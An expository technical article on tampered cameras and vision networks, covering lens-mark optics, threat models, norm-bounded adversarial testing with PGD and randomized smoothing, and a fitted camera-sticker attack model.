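# Tampered cameras and machine perception: which threat models to test against

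## What a camera records, how it can be tampered with, and what a threat model states

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to work out what is around a machine, such as where a road runs or whether a person is standing at a door. Many of these systems depend on cameras, which convert light into arrays of numbers. A neural network, a program whose parameters developers set by training it on examples, then converts those numbers into labels, outlines or distances. Camera tampering means altering the camera itself by covering it, marking or scratching its glass, turning it aside or adding an optical component. A mark on a lens affects every image the camera takes until somebody removes it, while a defaced road sign affects only the vehicles that pass it.

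Testing whether a system withstands tampering requires assumptions about who might alter the camera and how its images could change as a result. Researchers disagree about these assumptions, partly because they disagree about what an attacker would bother to do. They also disagree about optics, which matters because most things people can put on a camera produce only a narrow range of images.

### From the scene to the decision

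Light from the scene passes through the air and, on many outdoor cameras, a protective cover such as the front window of a security camera. A lens gathers the light through an opening, the aperture, and focuses it on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. An image signal processor turns the raw readings into a finished picture by correcting colour and brightness. Only that picture reaches the neural network. In a self-driving car, the network's output then goes to software that tracks nearby objects, predicts their motion, plans a path and steers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace errors along this whole chain in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, because a wrong label does harm only if the error persists through the later stages.

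The camera's cover is the easiest part to reach. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-facing sensors, reports that mud, dirt or insects on the cover dim the view or leave blind spots. The catalogue concerns faults, but mud has the same optical effect when someone puts it there deliberately. Changing the lens's focus or adding a piece of glass alters sharpness or geometry across the frame. The sensor sits deeper, and reaching it usually means opening the housing. Microscopic dust on the sensor creates static dark spots, and water in the housing can short the electronics and cut off the image.

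Someone can affect what the image signal processor does without touching it. On a camera with automatic exposure, a large dark mark can make the processor brighten the rest of the frame. Manufacturers calibrate the processor to cancel a camera's own unevenness, such as vignetting, the darkening towards the corners. But Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *3D Scene-Camera Representation with Joint Camera Photometric Optimization*, point out that the camera's condition changes over time and that smudges collect on the lens, so the factory correction stops matching the device. The network at the end of the chain receives numbers that don't record whether a dark patch came from a shadow or a thumbprint.

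### Attacks on the camera, on the scene and from a distance

Researchers first separate digital attacks from physical ones. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a digital attack as one in which the attacker edits the image after the camera has formed it. In a physical attack, the attacker introduces the change before capture, so it has to pass through the optics and the sensor. Fang and colleagues note that the camera filters out very small changes, which is why most physical attacks use changes large enough for a person to see.

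Physical attacks can alter the scene, alter the camera or interfere with sensors remotely. A scene-side attack changes something in view, for example by placing a printed patch on a traffic sign or a vehicle. The attacker needs access to that object but not to the camera, and the effect ends when the object leaves the frame. A camera-side attack changes the camera itself, so the effect persists when the scene changes. Remote interference requires no contact with the object or the camera, and it generally lasts only as long as the attacker keeps the source running. The camera attacks that Zhang and colleagues tabulate include lasers, infrared light, strong visible light and sound, all of which distort the image or what the software extracts from it. Their survey also includes radio-frequency interference against laser rangefinders and motion sensors.

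Some attacks fit more than one of these categories. A projector that casts a false image onto the road uses light from a distance, but it changes the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch that has little effect until a compact light source, such as a lamp, comes into view and causes a streak. This attack counts as camera-side because the lasting change is in the camera, even though the trigger is in the scene.

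Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should include attacks on the camera itself. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes the realistic attacker as someone who controls the surroundings and external objects but has no access to the sensors inside the system. Taken literally, this excludes a sticker on a lens, although the same survey lists manipulation of the imaging device among its subjects. The assumption that attackers can't access the sensors suits a camera on a high mast better than one on a parked car or beside a front door.

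### Why a mark on the lens becomes a wide, faint blur

A lens focuses light to a sharp point from only one distance. Light from a nearer or farther point lands on the sensor as a small disk, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls the circle of confusion. A camera that watches a road or a yard is focused metres away or farther, while a mark on its cover is only a few millimetres or centimetres away, so the mark is far out of focus.

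The size of the disk follows from the thin-lens equation. Let $f$ be the focal length, $d$ the distance from the mark to the lens, and $v$ the distance behind the lens at which light from the mark would come to a point:

$$\frac{1}{f} = \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{v}$$

When the camera focuses very far away, the sensor sits at distance $f$ behind the lens. The cone of light from the mark starts as wide as the aperture, $A$, and would narrow to nothing at $v$. The sensor cuts across the cone before that happens. By similar triangles the width of the cone at the sensor is $A(v-f)/v$, and substituting for $v$ gives

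$$\text{blur width} = \frac{A f}{d}.$$

In a small camera with $f = 6$ mm and $A = 3$ mm, light from a speck on a cover 20 mm in front of the lens would come to a focus about 8.6 mm behind the lens. The sensor is at 6 mm, where the cone of light is still 3 × 6 / 20 = 0.9 mm wide. With 3-micrometre pixels, the speck spreads over 300 pixels, or about 16% of the width of a frame 1,920 pixels across. In the same camera, a point 20 metres away blurs over less than a third of a pixel.

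Few cameras focus exactly at infinity, but focusing at a finite distance barely changes the blur. Dai and colleagues give the fuller formula for a camera focused at distance $F$, which multiplies the result above by $(F-d)/(F-f)$ when the mark is nearer than the focus. With $F$ at 5 metres, the blur shrinks from 300 pixels to 299. The distance to the mark matters much more. *FlashReFocus* (2026), a paper on refocusing photographs, explains that blur depends on the difference between inverse distances. Moving a speck from 20 mm to 10 mm therefore doubles the width of its blur on the sensor, while moving a car from 20 metres to 10 barely changes its blur.

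The faintness has a separate cause, which NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) explains. Each pixel collects light through a cone that fills the aperture. A particle on the glass blocks only the part of the cone that it covers, and the pixel darkens by that fraction. In the camera above, the cone is about 3 mm across where it passes through the cover, so a fully opaque dot 1 mm across covers one ninth of its area. The pixels behind the dot lose about 11% of their light and still receive the rest from the scene. The result is a soft grey patch with the shape of the aperture, usually round, whatever the shape of the particle.

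Closing the aperture makes a mark on the lens appear narrower but darker in the image. At 1.5 mm the speck spreads over only 150 pixels, but the 1 mm dot blocks about 44% of the light. Reg Willson, who developed the dust model at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared its output with photographs of a white target taken through a dusty lens at three aperture settings, and the patterns were similar. Once a mark is wider than the cone, it blocks the scene entirely for some pixels. That is why a finger close to the lens appears as a large, heavily blurred and nearly opaque blob in the test recordings described in *SSA-3DGS* (2026), which presents a method for removing such defects from three-dimensional reconstructions.

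Dirt also adds light, because it scatters stray light towards the sensor. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, put both effects in one equation:

$$I = I_0 \cdot (\alpha * k) + I_\alpha * k$$

Here $I$ is the recorded image and $I_0$ the clean one. The map $\alpha$ gives the fraction of light that passes through each point of the dirty layer, $I_\alpha$ is the light that the layer adds, and $k$ is the blur disk. The asterisk means that each point of the dirt pattern spreads over that disk. The blur affects only the dirt, so edges and texture in $I_0$ survive wherever some light gets through, though they are dimmer and under a haze. To test this model, Gu and colleagues projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene, separated the blocked light from the scattered light, and predicted how the scene would look under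 full illumination. The prediction differed from the actual photograph by 0.6% on average. They also recovered a camcorder's dirt pattern from the 7,200 frames of a five-minute video, without access to the camera. This worked because the pattern stayed fixed while the scene changed, which a defender can also exploit.

The equation severely limits what an attacker can do. Many digital attacks rely on fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, and a lens mark cannot produce them because any detail much finer than the blur disk washes out. It can produce only broad, soft, tinted patches. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) builds an attack from these patches.

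The limit has exceptions. Gu and colleagues found that their method only partly removes lens flare, the directional glare from a strong source such as the sun, because the added light depends on the source's position. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) distinguishes thin deposits, which scatter light from the surroundings, from thick ones, which reflect light off their own surface and can hide the scene completely. The disk is also an approximation. *FlashReFocus* lists what it omits: the true shape of the aperture, flaws in the lens, objects that hide one another, and processing inside the camera. The formula predicts how wide a mark will appear, but someone has to photograph the mark to learn exactly how it will look.

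### What a threat model states

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change, and what counts as success. *REVIVE* (2026), a method for restoring images from vandalised vehicle cameras, assumes an attacker who can cover or dirty one lens after the vehicle has entered service, but cannot modify the software, alter stored frames or compromise other sensors. The attacker aims to make the camera less useful by hiding or distorting what is in view. Each of these assumptions excludes some attacks, and passing a test based on them does not show that a system can withstand the excluded attacks.

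Attackers have two main kinds of goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network makes any error, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular error the attacker chose, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This requirement usually makes targeted attacks harder.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Definitions of grey-box vary. Fang and colleagues use it for an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for one who designs an attack on one model and tries it on another. None of these definitions covers the camera, but an attacker who wants a precise effect from a mark on a lens also needs to know the optics. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the streak from a scratch depends on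 the camera's geometry, the distance of the cover and the focus setting. An attacker who knows everything about the network but nothing about the lens therefore counts as white-box, yet may still fail to produce the intended effect.

A threat model states the attacker's access separately from the allowed actions. Access covers what the attacker can reach, for how long and how often. The allowed actions are what the attacker may do once there. Ten seconds beside a camera is enough time to spray paint on it but perhaps not to align a printed film.

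The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. A defence will tend to look good if the defender adds a filter against a design the attacker has already committed to, but the same defence may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker learns of the filter and designs again. An attacker who tampers with a camera also has to commit to a mark before knowing what will be in front of the camera.

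A threat model also needs to define a successful attack. Fang and colleagues set three conditions: the model is right before the change, the model is wrong after it, and a person would be right both times. The third condition suits a subtle sticker but excludes paint across the whole lens, which disables the camera but also prevents a person from recognising the scene. A definition borrowed from research on subtle changes can therefore leave out the crudest tampering.

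With these parts in place, the test itself fits in one line. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $g$ the network. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. Let $p$ be a change to the image and $P$ the set of changes that the test allows. The evaluator looks for

$$\max_{p \in P} \; \ell\big(g(p(x)),\, y\big),$$

the allowed change that does most damage to this image. Li and colleagues write the general form this way and derive two variants from it. For a targeted attack with chosen label $t$, the search rewards distance from the truth and closeness to the target:

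$$\max_{p \in P} \; \Big[\ell\big(g(p(x)),\, y\big) - \ell\big(g(p(x)),\, t\big)\Big].$$

For a universal perturbation, a single change has to serve for many images, so the search maximises the average loss over a distribution $D$ of images and labels:

$$\max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(g(p(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

A fixed mark on a lens calls for the universal version, in which the same $p$ applies to every image. On average, this can never do more damage than choosing a new $p$ from the same set for each image. Suppose there are two images and two possible marks, and each mark causes an error on a different image. An attacker who can change the mark between images causes both errors, but one who must leave the same mark in place causes only one. Success rates for attacks on single images therefore overstate what the same set of changes could do from a fixed position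 on the lens.

Almost all the disagreement is about what $P$ should contain. It can contain every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount, only the soft patches that a dot on a lens produces, or a set of photographs taken through real dirt. Using the maximum is also a choice, and it represents an opponent who searches for the worst case. Mud lands on a lens by chance, so an evaluator who cares about mud may prefer the average over $P$, weighted by how often each kind of dirt occurs.

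The phrase "threat model" is used both for $P$ and for the whole description of the attacker. Li and colleagues use it for "the set of allowable physical perturbations", and state separately that their attacker has access to the model. *REVIVE* uses it for the attacker's reach, limits and purpose. Either usage works alone, but people who use different ones can misunderstand each other. Suppose one researcher reports that a network is robust under a given threat model, meaning that no change in $P$ causes an error, and a critic replies that the threat model is unrealistic, meaning that no attacker would work that way. Both can be right, because a set of changes can be useful for measuring robustness without describing what any attacker plans to do. Keeping "threat model" for the full description and calling $P$ the perturbation set resolves some of the dispute. The remaining disagreement is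 over where $P$ should come from.

Researchers who favour numerical bounds include every change below a fixed size in the threat model, because such a limit is exact and lets laboratories compare results. Those who favour physically fitted changes include only what a real object in front of a real camera can produce. Security analysts who reason from likely attackers consider what a particular attacker wants and can reach, then test the actions that would serve that attacker best. Engineers who reason from operating conditions test the dirt, glare, weather and wear that the system will meet in service, whether or not anyone intends harm.

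## Testing against the worst change within a numerical bound

The simplest way to define the perturbation set $P$ is to allow every change to the pixels up to a fixed size, $\varepsilon$. This requires no assumptions about who the attacker is and no model of the lens. Two laboratories that use the same limit test against the same set of changes, whatever attacks they run. In some cases they can prove that no change in the set causes an error. For tampered cameras, the value of this test depends on whether a network that resists small numerical changes also resists the changes that a marked or dirty lens produces.

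### Two ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns a long list of pixel changes into a single size. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If $\delta_i$ is the change to number $i$, two widely used norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

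The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. A common limit is 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

A bound on the L2 norm limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels, so the attacker can concentrate them in a few pixels or spread them thinly over many. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

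Limits in different norms are hard to compare without converting them. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) states that the L2 size of a change is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times its L-infinity size, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. For 150,528 values, the square root is 388, so a change that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 12.2. A network that withstands every change of L2 size 1 may still fail badly when each value can change by up to 8/255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the norm and the limit as part of what "robust" means. It describes both norms as useful because they are explicit, though neither matches human perception.

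The main argument for norm bounds is that they are explicit. If a laboratory claims that a network is robust at 8/255, anyone who finds a damaging change can subtract the original image from the altered one and check that the change is within the bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes successful attacks on seven published defences, argues that a precise threat model shows exactly where a defence is supposed to work.

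### Searching for the worst change

An attacker with full access to the network finds damaging changes by computing the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each change times its gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker maximizes this sum by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then rises by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Each contribution may be tiny, but together the contributions from 150,528 values can alter the label even when the change is too faint to notice.

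This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the limit. It usually doesn't. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step, $s$, in the direction that raises the loss.
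4. Return any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with $g$ as the network, $\ell$ as the loss and $\Pi$ as the projection, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + s \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

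With a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at its original value of 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps. A fifth upward step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the basis of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each batch of training images and trains the network on the results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under an L-infinity limit of 8 levels, accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and the limit stayed the same, so accuracy fell only because the search improved. A better search might lower it further, so each figure is an upper bound on the network's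 accuracy against the worst change within the limit.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that the ceiling was close to the truth. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients, which matter because some defences cause gradient masking. These defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the damaging changes, so PGD fails while other searches succeed.

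*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of security evaluation. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) follows that paper's advice to measure success at several sizes of change, use varied attacks, and run more attack steps in evaluation than in training. Many evaluators now use AutoAttack, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as a combination of four complementary attacks with no parameters to tune. This prevents evaluators from getting a flattering result by accidentally choosing weak settings.

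### Proving that no damaging change exists

A certificate proves that no damaging change exists within a given set of changes to a given image. Even a thorough search cannot prove this, because it may miss a damaging change. Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates by randomised smoothing, which works on networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box.

The method adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a typical value moves by about 64 levels, so the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. That label then cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an L2 size below

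$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$ because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the original image. At least 99% of the cloud lies in the region where the network gives the winning label. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by the same amount, and some of it crosses into regions with other labels. Cohen and colleagues prove that the share that crosses is largest when the boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's move. With 99% of the cloud on the right side, that plane is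 2.326 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the cloud by $\|\delta\|_2$ uses up $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ of that distance, so the winning label keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(2.326 - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With the worst-case decision boundary, the winning label still has a probability of 88% at half the certified radius. This falls to 50% at the full radius, $\|\delta\|_2 = 0.58$, beyond which another label could win. Any other boundary would give the winning label at least as high a probability for the same size of change, so the guarantee holds without anyone inspecting the network.

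Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. A bound of 0.99 requires the network to assign that class to about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. Even if it assigns that class to all of them, the bound stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 0.95 when $\sigma$ is 0.25.

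More noise raises the cap but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labelled 67% of unaltered test images and certified the correct label at that radius for 49%. The best one for a radius of 3.0 correctly labelled 44% and certified the correct label for 12%.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system also has to label each image by a vote over noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one. The labeling time alone matters for a camera that delivers dozens of frames a second, though they measured it on 2019 hardware.

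They also prove that the votes alone can't certify any change larger than $R$, because for each such change, some network would produce the same votes on the original image but switch labels under that change. Without more information about the network, the certified set is exactly an L2 ball, meaning all changes up to a given L2 size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes, including one that uses uneven noise to certify larger changes in some directions than in others.

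Comparisons of certificates from different laboratories can also mislead. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against ranking classifiers by their average radius. Because $R$ rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1, a few very easy images can raise the average while the hard ones stay unprotected. Certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids this problem.

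### What the bounds were meant for

The norm ball is the set of all changes within the numerical bound. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" for an input designed to make a model fail, calls it a "toy game" in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He describes such games as "primarily tools for basic research" and says they do not represent real security problems.

In his account, the bound lets evaluators avoid labelling altered images by hand. Measuring errors requires the right answer for each image, and paying people to label millions of attack images is slow and expensive. If a change is small enough to leave the object recognisable, the altered image can keep the original's label. For this purpose, $\varepsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class, even if a person would notice the change.

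This also explains why he prefers L-infinity to L2 for images. Among the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. Random noise that left a 4 clearly legible had an L2 size of 4.8. An L2 limit loose enough to allow that noise would also allow a change that turns one digit into another. In L-infinity, the noise is the smaller change. It measures 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits he found is 0.76 apart.

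Goodfellow had hoped that whatever solved the toy game would also work on images that are harder to score. By 2018 he found the outcome disappointing. The best defences were trained directly on the measured quantity and did not generalise beyond the norm ball. Certificates had the same limit, since each applied to a particular norm.

### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formalizes the problem of a defender who prepares for one set of changes while the attacker draws from a larger set that contains it. Only experiments can show how much robustness carries over to the larger set.

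*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that resisting one kind of bounded change can conflict with resisting another. The proof uses artificial data with one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. A small L-infinity change can reverse all the weak clues at once but can't flip the strong one. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an attacker bounded in L1 can put the whole allowed change into flipping the strong clue. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists L-infinity changes but fails against L1 changes, while one that relies on the weak clues does the opposite. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for this data does better than always guessing the same class. Real images are much more complicated, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so the proof shows only that such a conflict is possible.

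Their experiments show how large the gap can be. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an L-infinity and an L1 change, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L-infinity change and a rotation and shift of up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels. The training helped very little against rotations and shifts alone. The averages they report imply an accuracy of about 9% there, compared with 5.9% for a network with no adversarial training.

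The effect isn't symmetrical. A network trained against L1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, so some robustness carried over in that direction. Training against two types at once worked better, with 61.1% accuracy against the worse of L-infinity and L1, and 65.7% against the worse of L-infinity and rotation. But each added type requires more computation in training, and the developer has to think of it beforehand.

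Combining changes lowered accuracy further. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget, using part of it on a rotation and shift and the rest on pixel changes. The accuracy of the network trained on both types fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A similar combination could easily occur on a real camera, because a person who smears the lens may also knock the camera slightly out of line.

These accuracies are also upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that Tramèr and Boneh's figures might fall if they restarted their attacks from random points, although they report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. The concern is reasonable in general, because a weak attack can make a network look robust, as happened on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their digit classifier,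 trained on L-infinity changes, also held up well against L2 changes as large as 4.5. But when Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and attacked it without using gradients, its accuracy was 11.3% at an L2 size of only 2. The apparent L2 robustness was due to gradient masking. The network had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, which blocks small changes but also leaves the gradient at zero, so PGD had nothing to follow.

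Kang and colleagues ran a broader test on 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack and proposed reserving six of them for testing: L1 changes, warping, changes to the compressed form of the image, striped noise, and simulated fog and snow. The attacker optimises the fog and snow to cause errors, so they are harsher than random weather. For each attack, a network's score is its total accuracy across six sizes of change, as a percentage of the best total that training against that attack achieves. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack.

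| Training (limit in levels) | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, 16, and L2, 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Norm-bounded training helped against attacks it had not included. Even the weakest adversarially trained network in the table had more than double the ordinary network's average score on those attacks. But beyond a training limit of about 8 levels, the L-infinity score and the held-out average moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who looked only at the L-infinity score would have preferred the network trained at 32 levels to the one trained at 4, although the 32-level network did worse on the held-out attacks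 and on unaltered images.

L2 training did better, substantially improving the scores on five of the six held-out attacks, all except fog. That is discouraging for lens tampering, because fog is probably the closest of the six to a smear or haze on the glass. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacked images, helped somewhat. It raised a standard network's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

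The figures in the table come from 2019 networks, and the size of the gap may differ in current ones. Recent studies still test how well robustness to one type of change carries over to others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks on L-infinity attacks and then tests them across six datasets on 23 types of change, all synthetic, including L1 and L2 attacks. It examines how architecture, pre-training and training method affect the result. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a new form of adversarial training, reports consistent gains over earlier forms on image corruptions absent from training. These gains are relative to other adversarially trained networks, so they don't show that the gap has closed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and recommends using a model of how images vary, instead of a norm ball, to define the allowed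 changes.

### Measuring a mark on the lens against the bound

The small camera described earlier shows how little lens tampering a norm bound covers. A 1 mm opaque dot on its cover blocks about 11% of the light to the pixels behind it. If pixel values are proportional to light, a pale wall at level 200 darkens by 22 levels. Most cameras compress bright tones, so the drop is closer to 10 levels, still over the limit of 8. The dot can be no wider than about 0.5 to 0.8 mm to stay within that limit against a white background, depending on how the camera processes brightness.

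The L2 certificate covers even less, because a lens mark affects many pixels. Once the image is scaled to 224 pixels wide, the 1 mm dot in front of the pale wall has an L2 size of roughly 2 to 4, several times the certified radius of 0.58. A uniform haze that brightens every value by a single level also exceeds the radius, at 1.5. The certificate therefore gives no assurance about that haze, though the haze may not fool the network.

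For marks faint enough to fall inside the bound, a certificate is very strong evidence. It holds for marks of any shape or colour, deliberate or accidental, and requires no knowledge of the camera's optics. Passing a PGD test is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a change that causes an error.

A network that fails a PGD test is not necessarily vulnerable to a tampered lens, because PGD can use fine patterns and choose a new one for each image. A network whose accuracy drops to 45.8% at 8 levels might still withstand every soft, fixed patch of that strength.

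An evaluator could cover the 1 mm dot in front of a fully white scene by raising the limit to 28 levels, if pixel values are proportional to light. But the higher limit would also allow every fine pattern of that strength, nearly all of which a mark on the lens could not produce, and training the network to resist them would make it less accurate. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training at 32 levels reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 16 percentage points and gave a lower score on the held-out attacks than training at 4.

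## Testing against what a tampered lens can produce: the camera sticker

An evaluator can build the perturbation set from photographs of real lens marks to exclude patterns that no mark could produce. Li and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with a mostly translucent sticker placed over a camera's lens. They asked whether someone could make a network mislabel every object of a certain type by altering only the camera. They argued that such attacks are relevant to choosing the "right" threat model because they pose a physical risk whenever an attacker has access to a camera.

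If the perturbation set contains only printable dots as they appear through a lens, a failed test shows that a real object could cause the error.

### A formula for one dot

The sticker carries a few coloured dots, which appear in the image as soft, out-of-focus patches. Li and colleagues model each patch with alpha blending, a standard method in computer graphics for laying a partly transparent colour over a picture. If $x(i,j)$ is the scene's value at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the value with the dot in place is

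$$x'(i,j) = \big(1-a(i,j)\big)\,x(i,j) + a(i,j)\,c,$$

where $c$ is the dot's colour and $a$ is its opacity, from 0 for clear to 1 for solid. The opacity is highest at the dot's centre and fades with the distance $\rho$ from it:

$$a(i,j) = a_{\max}\,\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\rho^2}{r^2}\right)^{\beta}\right].$$

Eight numbers describe a dot. Two give its centre, three give its red, green and blue values, and the other three are the peak opacity $a_{\max}$, the radius $r$ and the exponent $\beta$, which controls how sharply the opacity falls at the edge. With $\beta = 1$ the opacity follows a bell curve, and larger values give a flatter middle and a steeper edge. At distance $r$ from the centre, the opacity is 37% of its peak for any $\beta$. Each further dot is added by applying the formula to the previous result, so two overlapping dots of opacity 0.3 let through 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the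 scene's light.

If the scene value at a pixel is 0.8, the dot's value is 0.1 and its opacity is 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The dot darkens it by 0.21, or about 54 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

The sticker formula has the same structure as Gu and colleagues' equation for a dirty lens, but it adds the same amount of light, $a \times c$, in any lighting. The light that real dirt adds comes from the surroundings and varies with them. For a pale dot with a value of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.3, the formula adds 0.24 even when the scene is completely black. A real dot would add much less on a dark night because it would have hardly any light to scatter. A fitted colour is therefore reliable only in lighting similar to that of the photographs used for the fit.

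### Fitting the formula to photographs

With arbitrary parameters, the formula also produces dots that no printer could make. Li and colleagues therefore photographed 50 real dots through a camera and adjusted the parameters until the simulated dots matched the photographs. They measured the match by structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. For patches $u$ and $v$ it is

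$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+k_1)\,(2\sigma_{uv}+k_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+k_1)\,(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+k_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance between the two patches. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The brightness terms lower the score when a simulated dot is too dark, and the variance and covariance terms lower it when the simulated dot hides texture that is visible through the real one.

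*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of a decade of such attacks, describes SSIM as a way to avoid damaging the camera's picture. A close fit does not by itself prevent damage, since the formula could also closely match a solid black blot. How much of the scene stays visible depends on the number, size and opacity of the dots.

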